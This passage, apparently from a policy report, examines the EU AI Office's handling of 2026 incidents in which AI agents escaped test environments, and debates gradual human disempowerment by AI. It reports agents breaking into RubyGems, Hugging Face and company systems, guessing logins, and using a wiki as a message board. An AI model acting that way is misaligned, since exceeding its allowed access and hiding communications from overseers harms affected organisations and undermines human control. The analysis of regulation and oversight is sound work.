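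A week later, Google disclosed a similar case. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that during a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model had found information online, guessed login details and entered the systems of three real companies.

### Which incidents did the companies report?

| Incident | When | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | No formal report by 18 September |
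| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | Yes |
| Wiki in Graz (OpenAI) | Confirmed on 5 September | Accounts conflict |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Disclosed by 31 July | Unclear |
| Three companies (Google) | Disclosed on 18 September | Unclear |

A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not sent a formal report on the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident by then and was in contact with the company.

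Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported its agents' use of a German-language website as a message board. The website appears to be the Graz wiki, but according to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed a report about the wiki on 7 September. The Commission may have been confirming the report about Hugging Face instead, which would explain the contradiction.

OpenAI may not have had to report the RubyGems incident. Article 55's reporting duty covers only "serious incidents", which Article 3(49), as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A four-day freeze on new accounts fits none of these well. The definition also refers to the malfunctioning of an AI system, whereas Article 55 regulates models.

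The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, goes further and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the Code didn't apply if the researchers are right about the attempted exploit, but it would have a better case if the agents only fetched public information. The deadline runs from the date OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement.

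Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting by stating in its template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A report still invites questions that a company might prefer to avoid.

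Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. The OpenAI cases support this claim, since the Office received a report about a break-in that OpenAI had announced publicly, but none about one that outsiders had to uncover. According to Bot Mutiny, members of the scientific panel told Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. The known cases are too few to estimate how many, but the RubyGems case shows the concern is justified.

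### From voluntary documents to formal requests

The Commission reacted publicly on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began and it could compel anyone to answer. Senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported. The first formal requests followed on 24 August but went mainly to companies with which the Office had little contact.

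The Commission's tone hardened in September. On the 11th, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models. According to Cornelißen, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. A few days later, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to bring the leading developers together to discuss how to pace the technology. Soares reports that the Commission nevertheless rejected the idea that Europe needed new safeguards, and that a spokesperson said it already had "everything in place".

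OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found the material insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Commission was demanding answers from them, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed two days later. In November the Commission asked for more information.

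According to the European Commission and Uuk, the questions covered:

- every instance in which a model had breached containment, meaning the isolated environment in which the company was testing it;
- whether and where the incidents had affected the EU;
- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices;
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

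The question about every breach is the most useful because it can make up for the weakness of the reporting duty, under which a company may decide that an escape wasn't serious enough to report. Once the Commission has formally asked about all escapes, a company that leaves one out can be fined for giving an incomplete answer.

The question is useful only if the company knows what its agents did. When OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems incident, it was still investigating how its agents had behaved during training, according to The Brussels Times. A company could answer honestly and still omit an escape that left few traces. If newer models are harder to monitor, as the Commission's last question suggests, such omissions will become more common.

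The AI Office was not especially quick. Ten weeks passed between the start of its powers and the first reports of formal requests to the two companies, and the RubyGems incident had happened almost three months before that. Some of the delay came from the Office's choice to try voluntary cooperation first. That was reasonable for a new regulator, but the Office could have sent a short formal request in early August while the voluntary talks continued.

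The US Federal Trade Commission moved at a similar speed. On 14 October, it sent both companies formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny.

### Are OpenAI and Anthropic under investigation?

Euronews and Constantin both wrote in October that the EU was investigating the two companies. That was true in the everyday sense of "investigating", but the EU had not opened formal proceedings.

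The Commission uses requests for information to collect facts. It can send one without accusing the company of anything, and it may drop the matter afterwards. Fining proceedings, by contrast, are a case against a particular company.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc.

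By 6 December the Commission had received answers from both companies but had not announced any finding that either had broken the Act. Five months after the Hugging Face incident, the public didn't know how many other escapes the companies had disclosed in their replies.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Companies have a strong argument, based on the Act's wording, that Article 55 doesn't apply to a model still in testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, so a model in testing arguably isn't yet a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense.

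Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had not envisaged agents escaping from tests. Bot Mutiny also quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service.

The Act's structure supports him. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moments when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. Under the Act's definitions, both involve someone supplying the product. OpenAI had not supplied Hugging Face with the agents that broke into it.

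The Commission takes a much wider view of when the duties apply. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and it can end months before release.

Several provisions support the Commission:

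- Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use.
- Article 52 can require a provider to notify the Commission before training has even begun.
- Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

The reference to development in Article 55 is the best of these arguments, because it is in a binding article and would mean little if the duty ignored everything before release. But it doesn't settle when the duty begins, since a company could argue that it has to consider risks from development only once its model is on the market. Recital 97 offers less support than it seems to, because it also repeats that models used only for research and development before release fall outside the definition.

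Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission might also argue that a test counts as such once it reaches Hugging Face's servers. This argument is weak because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, so it covers trials deliberately held in the real world, not accidents.

In practice, the Commission may enforce the Act less broadly than it claims it can. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

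The comparison makes good sense as policy, since it makes no difference to the people harmed whether the model was on sale. Its legal basis is less clear, because the Act contains no rule that ends the testing exemption when a model escapes. The official's position also differs from the statement to Soares. If the duties begin with pre-training, the Commission could act against a dangerously careless test before a model escaped. Bloomberg's sources described a case closer to that broader view, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

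Much depends on what happened to the model in question.

| Status of the model | Case for applying Article 55 |
|---|---|
| Already on the EU market when it escaped | Strong, because the exemption covers only activity before release |
| Still in testing, but released in the EU later | Reasonable, because the provider must then have dealt with risks from development |
| Never released in the EU | Weak, because Articles 2 and 3 both favour the company |

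Euronews reported that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. If the companies later released those models there, the Commission could examine whether they had dealt with the risks the tests exposed. In September the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen, so outsiders can't easily tell how strong its case is.

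Developers often test new versions of models they already sell. The Commission could treat the old and new versions as one model at different stages of its life, while the developer could insist that the new version is a separate, unreleased model. The timing of the incidents also complicates enforcement, because the duties applied in May and July 2026 but the power to fine companies began only in August. A company could object to a fine for earlier conduct, though the objection would be weaker if it still hadn't filed a required report after 2 August.

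Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori also asked whether an AI company should be able to avoid blame by saying it never wanted its system to escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent that. Regulators should examine the precautions, because otherwise a developer with weak containment would have the same excuse as one that had taken every reasonable measure.

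A Commission official's statement cannot settle any of this. If the Commission fines either company, the company can challenge the fine in court, and the judges may have to decide how far the exemption goes. That is a good reason to open proceedings even if the Commission isn't sure of winning, because developers and the AI Office need to know the exemption's limits before the next escape.

### What could the Commission do about an unreleased model?

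Even if the Act does apply, some of its strongest powers, those to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, cover models that are on the market. The Commission can't withdraw a model that exists only on its developer's servers. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, believes the legal powers are sufficient, but he too described restriction and recall to Soares as measures for models already on the EU market.

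Another problem, according to Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is that a provider can say it has fixed the fault, or has shut the model down and switched to another. By the time the Commission is ready to act against a particular model, the company may no longer need it.

Pandit would rather have regulators check whether companies keep their promises under the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. He also wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company fixes the problem.

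This approach suits the incidents better than a recall because it covers how a company runs tests on any model. A company could also volunteer such a safeguard as a binding commitment.

In mid-September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, and the Commission said it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to their "alignment and control" techniques, according to Euractiv. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the AI Act, since OpenAI was also under pressure from the press and from its current and former employees.

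The Commission has influence over both companies largely because they have products to protect in Europe and any fine would be based on their worldwide turnover. If a developer offered no models or systems in the EU, the AI Office would probably have no power over it under the Act, even if the developer let an agent escape and do the same damage to a European company.

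## Who checks the AI Office, and does it have the means to monitor?

The AI Board and the Advisory Forum can question the AI Office but cannot overrule it. The EU's courts can cancel its decisions, and the European Parliament and national governments can change the law it applies. These checks do more to stop the Office from going too far than to make it act when it hesitates. The Office also needs staff to act. When its enforcement powers began, it had 71 people in the two units that deal with compliance and the safety of advanced models.

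### What the AI Board can do

Member states must choose Board representatives with enough authority at home to coordinate the national bodies that apply the Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway attend as observers. Moldova gained observer status in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*.

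The Board has a permanent sub-group for market surveillance authorities and another for the authorities that oversee certification bodies. The market surveillance group could help monitor models. If authorities in Spain and Poland find the same fault in two unrelated products, they may discover through the group that both products use the same model.

The tasks in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 66* range from coordinating national authorities to promoting AI literacy. Under the provisions most relevant to models, the Board may:

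- advise on how to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models;
- issue opinions on its own initiative about anything to do with applying the Act;
- give the Commission opinions on qualified alerts;
- receive member states' opinions on those alerts, and hear about their experience with AI systems built on general-purpose models.

The Board's power to issue opinions unasked is useful because it could object if the Office closed an alert without investigating. The Board would have to know about the alert, though, and the Commission could still ignore its opinion.

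| What the Commission wants to do | What it owes the Board |
|---|---|
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Consult the Board first |
| Use its powers after a qualified alert (Article 90) | Inform the Board first |
| Decide whether a code of practice is adequate (Article 56) | Take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Fine a model provider (Article 101) | Share information about the fine, as appropriate |

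None of these duties gives the Board a veto, and Recital 149 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) describes the Board's tasks as advisory. The duty to take "utmost account" of an opinion is the strongest of the four, because the Commission would find it awkward to depart from the Board's view without explaining why.

Member-state governments have a binding vote on the Commission's implementing acts, such as its rules on evaluations and fines. A committee of their representatives, separate from the Board, votes on each draft and can block it with a large enough majority. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this power slightly by removing the Commission's option of approving a code of practice through an implementing act. Governments now influence that decision mainly through the Board's opinion.

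The Board may also meet too rarely to influence an urgent decision. It expects to meet next in early March 2027. If the scientific panel sent a complete alert on 10 January, the Office would have to decide by 24 January, more than a month before the Board met. The chair can ask for an earlier meeting, and members could comment in writing, but they would have to organise this within days.

### The Board's record and its new chair

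The Board held ten meetings between September 2024 and November 2026. According to the European Commission, it has endorsed assessments of two codes of practice, guidance on AI in medical devices and several papers on technical standards. None of these documents examines a particular model.

The Board spends much of its time on promoting AI. In March 2026 its members reviewed the first year of the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, an investment and adoption programme (European Commission, *Seventh AI Board meeting*, 2026). In June the Commission presented a proposed law on cloud computing and AI development.

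The meeting of 18 November 2026 covered a similar mix of topics. The EU's special envoy for industrial AI outlined plans for getting more companies to use AI, and members heard about support for small businesses and road tests of self-driving vehicles. They also reviewed technological developments and compared their experiences of market surveillance and banned practices. Uuk mentions no separate discussion of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, although the Commission was waiting for more information from both companies that month.

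At the same meeting the Board endorsed new rules of procedure under which members will elect a chair for a two-year term. Until then the chair had rotated every six months with the presidency of the EU Council, where national governments meet. The Board's original rules, published by the European Commission (2024), required it to settle on a permanent method for choosing its chair by 1 January 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that the Board missed that date because governments could not agree.

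Giving the chair a two-year term should help. Poland, Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland each held the chair for only two meetings, which left little time to learn what the AI Office was doing and press it on unanswered questions. The Office will still provide the secretariat and prepare the agenda, so the chair will need to insist on discussing subjects the Office would rather avoid.

### What can the Advisory Forum, Parliament and the courts do?

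The Advisory Forum gives opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them. It must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The report gives 174 outsiders a regular chance to criticise in public, whereas the panel's alerts may remain confidential.

The Forum started late, and Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and other groups protested in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The Commission announced the members only on 1 June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, the Forum elected two co-chairs, one from a digital-rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company. It heard from the Office about enforcement and considered working on AI companions or AI agents. Advice on agents would be more useful for supervising models, given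 the year's incidents.

The European Parliament cannot give the AI Office orders, but it can demand explanations. Piotr Müller, a Polish member, asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen answered with staff numbers for the whole Office and its safety unit. Outsiders would know much less about the Office's capacity without such questions.

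Parliament also has a joint working group that follows how the Commission applies the Act. The group strongly criticised the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The Commission confirmed the Code as adequate anyway.

Parliament has more influence when it legislates. It adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It can block a delegated act, including one that raises the computing threshold for systemic-risk models, and it sets the EU's annual budget with the Council. It can also dismiss the entire Commission, but that would be far too drastic a response to a problem such as a late model evaluation.

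A company can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to cancel a decision against it. For AI systems the Office supervises, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* allows only that court to review such decisions. A national judge who authorises an inspection can check that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot ask for the Office's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary.

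It is much harder to take the Office to court for doing nothing. Parliament or a member state can sue the Commission for failing to act, but under Articles 92 and 93 the Commission "may" evaluate a model or demand changes and is not required to. Judges would be reluctant to turn that choice into a duty. A hospital that thinks the Office ignored a dangerous model therefore lacks the clear legal route open to a company that thinks its fine is too high.

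### Who supervises which AI systems?

Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls the division of work between EU and national authorities a "hybrid enforcement model". The boundary between their responsibilities for AI systems was politically sensitive. A negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2026) lists it as one of five topics for the talks between Parliament and governments on 28 April 2026.

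Before the Digital Omnibus, Article 75 let the Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model, but it didn't say that this power was exclusive. The amended version on EUR-Lex makes the Office "exclusively competent" and extends the rule to companies in the same corporate group. Without that extension, a developer could have avoided the Office's supervision by selling its chatbot through a sister company.

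Three exceptions leave national authorities in charge of AI systems for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, even when the provider also built the model. A fourth exception covers certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

| AI system | Who supervises its provider? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the developer of the underlying model | AI Office |
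| A hiring tool from the developer's sister company | AI Office |
| A hiring tool from an unrelated start-up, using the same model | National authority |
| The developer's own safety software for a power grid | National authority |
| An assistant inside a very large online platform, whoever built the model | AI Office |
| A system that an EU institution develops for its own use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

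The four exceptions do not apply to the separate rule for very large platforms and search engines. That rule already applies to ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Office therefore supervises ChatGPT both as OpenAI's own system and as a designated search engine, as well as the models behind it.

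Two Commission teams now have to work on the same product. Under Recital 32 of the Omnibus, the assessment of a platform's AI starts from the platform's own risk assessment, safeguards and audits under the Digital Services Act. The recital also says that officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If an audit of a search engine revealed that its model had evaded a safeguard, the AI Office might have to request the evidence again under the AI Act. In a study summarised by Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the teams connect their risk assessments.

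### Stronger powers over systems than over models

The Omnibus gave the Office some powers over AI systems that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. The Office can order the company to preserve documents, and if it finds a breach, it can recover all the costs of its work. Recital 33 also provides for periodic penalties.

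The Office can search a developer's Brussels office to investigate a chatbot, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no similar power to investigate the model that generates the chatbot's answers. A search about the chatbot could still turn up useful records about the model, and Article 75a allows the Office to use what it finds for any purpose under the AI Act. But the Office can search only premises in the EU, and many leading developers do most of their research in the United States.

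Article 75a also allows "simple" requests for information about AI systems, which may be where the Office got the title of its first requests to model providers.

Under this split, a national authority that finds a fault in a start-up's hiring tool can order the start-up to fix it, but the cause may lie in a model that only the Office can investigate. The Office is just as likely to know that a model gives biased answers without knowing which employers use it. Each therefore needs information from the other, and the Office has to share it with 27 national systems while also taking on its new supervision of chatbots and platforms.

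### Staff and money

Published staff figures differ because they cover different parts of the AI Office.

| Group | Staff |
|---|---|
| Whole AI Office | More than 140 |
| AI safety unit | About 40 |
| Safety and compliance units together | 71 |
| Further posts expected in those two units during 2027 | About 40 |

The total for the Office comes from Virkkunen's answer to Parliament, which also said the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. The Next Web counted 36 in July 2026. McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people, but this is probably the size of the existing safety team, since Soares gives the same number for it. The combined figure and the planned posts are from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

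Only about half of the Office's staff work in the compliance and safety units. The compliance unit also handles AI systems, so the team that examines advanced models has closer to 40 people than 140.

Even if every new post went to the safety unit, its roughly 80 people would have to oversee the hundred or more models likely to exceed the computing threshold by the end of 2028, and also handle incident reports, alerts and any court cases. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a civil-society group, that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. The two units would have about 111 between them once the Commission filled the new posts.

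Filling these posts may take time. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had difficulty recruiting, though its safety unit had attracted some top technical researchers. The Office's chief scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, can improve the design of tests, but the Office still needs people to run them.

To address the problem, the Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 64 that entitles the Office to "adequate resources", and recital 29 calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. Yet the Commission is advertising contract positions. Contract staff may be quicker to hire, but an investigation can last years, and a specialist who leaves halfway through takes knowledge of the model with them.

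Neither provision specifies an amount of funding, and the promise of adequate resources is subject to the EU's normal budget process. The Office can recover its costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules, but that does not help pay for testing a model before the Office has found a problem. A fixed fee for every provider of a systemic-risk model would be a better source of money, because the Office could rely on it even in years with no infringements.

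The Office can also bring in outside evaluators, though Christoph warns that few are qualified to assess the most advanced models. No formal evaluation is publicly known, so the Commission has yet to show that it can use its right of access to models to reach a finding that would survive a court challenge.

### How does it compare with other regulators?

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within a British government department, is the closest comparison in Europe. Its main job is to test advanced models. Leading developers have voluntarily let it examine some models before release, but it cannot fine developers or order them to withdraw a model.

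The AI Office has the powers that the Institute lacks, but also many more jobs. Its staff write guidance, handle complaints, supervise chatbots, support the Board and prepare legal cases, while the Institute can concentrate on research and testing. The Institute's approach is probably better for finding an unknown danger in a new model, but the Office is in a much better position to make the company fix it. Closer cooperation would therefore help the Office more than copying the Institute's work. According to Uuk, Virkkunen called in autumn 2026 for national AI safety organisations to work together more closely.

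The Commission's Digital Services Act team is another useful comparison because it enforces a similar law against some of the same companies. Christoph writes that this team had more staff to draw on and direct experience from years of enforcing competition law. The AI Office can borrow that team's legal procedures, but competition lawyers cannot determine whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability.

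### Is the AI Office politically independent?

The Office is only as independent as the Commission it belongs to. Article 70 requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but Article 64 contains no such requirement for the Office. The EU treaties require commissioners to be independent of national governments, but do not separate their decisions on AI enforcement from their other policies.

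One of those policies is to get Europeans to build and use more AI. The European Commission presents the AI Act as part of a package with its investment plan and its AI Factories, which give companies access to computing power. The Office has units for robotics and innovation as well as for compliance and safety. An official who wants to take a popular model off the market may therefore have colleagues in the same Office whose job is to help start-ups use it.

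The Commission also negotiates trade agreements for the EU, including with the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. A large fine on any of them could complicate unrelated talks. According to McNeil, earlier fines on American technology companies had already irritated President Donald Trump.

Some evidence suggests that these pressures matter. The New York Times, in an article summarised by Uuk, found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. It also reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate more heavily, given that doing so could cause economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

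But the Commission does not always give in to political pressure. McNeil reports that it fined large technology companies billions of euros in the week before its AI powers began. The risk is real, but neither article shows that the Commission softened a decision about a particular model provider for political reasons.

An independent agency would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it would lack the Commission's legal staff and some of its influence over large companies. EU case law also limits how much discretion the EU can give an agency. As a safeguard with fewer drawbacks, the Commission could keep its enforcement units separate from those that promote AI and publish its reasons whenever it drops a case.

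### The critics and the Commission's reply

Criticism of the AI Office grew in the autumn of 2026, after the agent incidents, and some of it came from von der Leyen's own party. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of hers, said that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology that changes so quickly, and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like.

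Brando Benifei told Soares that the Commission must give the Office political support, money and technical expertise so that it can act at once. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, said the first information requests were necessary but not enough to enforce the Act.

In the November open letter to EU leaders, signatories asked for full enforcement and checks on what companies declare. They also want the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. They reject the idea that Europe must choose between safety and competitiveness, arguing that their measures would benefit European companies.

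The Commission replies that it already has the tools it needs. Virkkunen described the Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents and argued that regulation can build the trust that innovation depends on.

The Commission's reply is fairly convincing about legal powers, except for models still in testing. Benifei agrees with the Commission on that point, and most critics want it to use its existing powers sooner and employ enough people to do so, rather than draw up a new list of penalties. The Commission's answer to these demands is weak, and its plan to add about 40 posts in 2027 suggests that it doesn't consider its present staff sufficient either.

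## Does the definition of systemic risk cover a gradual loss of human influence?

More staff would help the AI Office only against dangers that the AI Act covers. The Act covers a gradual loss of human influence only if that loss meets the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The definition probably covers a loss of influence to one very advanced model, but probably not a loss that builds up across many ordinary models, which is closer to the danger that researchers described. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator was known to have ruled on the question.

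### The gradual disempowerment thesis

The main account of this danger is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a conference paper by Kulveit et al. (2025). It starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. A company needs workers and customers. When people strike, vote a government out or take their money elsewhere, the institution has to respond.

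AI can remove that need step by step. Suppose a government replaces its tax inspectors with AI, then its benefits officers, and later most of its police and military planners. Each change may save money and even improve the service. By the end, a strike by officials would no longer stop anything. If companies that employ hardly anyone pay most of the tax, the government also loses less when ordinary workers become poorer. Citizens could still vote, but they would have lost much of the leverage that made politicians keep their promises.

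Kulveit et al. apply the argument to the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, AI takes over people's jobs and then the decisions about what to produce. In culture, it produces a growing share of what people read and watch, and may exploit their psychological weaknesses. In the state, it runs an efficient bureaucracy that has little need for democratic participation. When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it faster in the others, since economic power influences politics and culture, and cultural changes affect how people vote and spend. Kulveit et al. warn that the loss could be effectively irreversible, and count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe.

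A gradual loss of human influence does not require an AI system that seeks power or escapes from its developer. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* calls this loss a "Phase 2" problem. In Phase 1, people have to make AI do what they intend (alignment) and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they still face a world in which most work and decisions no longer require them.

### How strong is the thesis?

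The most detailed criticism is in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Its first argument is that people who lose their wages may still own shares, land and the AI itself. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. On this view, a small group would become extremely rich and powerful, but humans as a whole would stay in charge.

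This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but it doesn't apply to people who own no shares. Most people would still have lost much of their ability to steer the economy and the state, and Article 3(65) doesn't require a harm to reach everybody.

Another argument in the notes is that the heads of the leading governments and AI companies might not let themselves lose power. There are only a few dozen of these leaders, and if developers had solved alignment, they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and agree to prevent it. The guess in the notes is therefore that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

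*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* uses an analogy to suggest why loyal advisers might not be enough. Monkeys live in a valuable forest next to a city, and some have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. Other people and organisations in the city care mainly about their own growth and security. The representatives can see what is happening but lack the power to stop the city from expanding. The analogy works better for ordinary citizens than for presidents and chief executives, who would start out with most of the power.

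Handing decisions to AI might even benefit people. The Alignment Forum notes describe humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argue that refusing to let well-aligned AI take over could be a grave mistake. Delegation isn't harmful in itself, but it becomes a loss of influence when people can no longer take back the power to decide. A patient who lets a surgeon operate hasn't lost control of her life, because she can choose another surgeon or refuse the next operation.

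A sudden AI takeover might leave no chance to respond, whereas people could study a gradual loss of influence as it happened and use AI to help correct it. That is a reason to be less alarmed about the early stages. But people also lose means of responding as the process continues, since workers whom nobody needs can't strike effectively. The process may also be gradual only by comparison with a sudden takeover. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* predicts that it will take not very many years.

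In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the thesis treats people as too passive. Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes the loss worse but none that slows it. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening and organise in response, perhaps to the point of serious social conflict, so the trend could split, stall or reverse. The AI Act is arguably an early example of such a reaction. But Jedlička also lists lock-in among the forces at work, and if laws come too late, people may no longer remember how to do without the machines.

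The thesis is a convincing account of how most people could lose influence without any dramatic failure, but it is much less convincing as a prediction that all of them will.

### Collapse or drift?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

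For example, AI-generated lies might wear down trust in elections over ten years while layoffs and cyber-attacks weaken the economy. If an attack on the power grid then coincided with a disputed election, the country would fail to recover from a crisis that a healthy country would get through within weeks.

The drift that Kulveit et al. describe is also gradual, but it needs no trigger and no collapse. Basic services continue and may even improve, while institutions slowly stop serving the people who depend on them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups both ideas under "gradual loss of control" and stresses that no single agent or defining event causes it.

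A collapse fits into EU law more easily than a drift does. Recital 110 lists disruptions of critical sectors, which include the failure of a power grid, and it also mentions events that set off chain reactions. In a drift, the AI Office has no comparable event to point to. But the two share another legal difficulty, because the small harms that lead up to a collapse may also come from many models, including weak ones.

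### Harm to society and the market

Most of the definition in Article 3(65) fits a gradual loss of human influence. It covers negative effects on "the society as a whole", and people losing the ability to steer their society would be a clear example. Recital 110 also lists negative effects on democratic processes and economic security.

A provider might argue that delegating work to AI has no negative effect if people chose it and got better services. That would be a fair defence while they could still reverse the decision. It would fail once a ministry had dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work, because the citizens who approved the initial delegation might never have agreed to those dismissals.

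Recital 110 seems to cover slow change as well as accidents and chain reactions. Its open-ended list of risks includes discrimination that harms "communities or societies" and disinformation that threatens democratic values, both of which usually build up over years. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu also states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and that its autonomy and access to tools influence them. All of these can affect how much work people hand over to the model.

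The negative effects must be actual or "reasonably foreseeable". A published thesis shows only that some researchers foresee them, and its critics disagree. A provider's own sales records would be better evidence. If they showed that half of its public-sector customers no longer had officials review the model's decisions, the provider would struggle to argue that further dependence was unforeseeable.

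The recitals of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* leave signatories of the Code of Practice less room to wait for proof. In them, signatories recognise the precautionary principle, which allows action before the science is complete, and accept that they should take "the extrapolation of current adoption rates" into account when identifying systemic risks. Adoption rates are relevant to a gradual loss of human influence because its main early sign is a trend in how people use AI.

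A gradual loss of human influence could also meet the requirement of an impact on the EU market without much difficulty. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) prefer a broad view of this requirement, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal framework that makes up the market, to a narrow view in which only economic effects count. Replacing millions of workers would have a significant impact under either view. Only a purely cultural loss, such as people letting chatbots form their opinions, might need the broad view to qualify.

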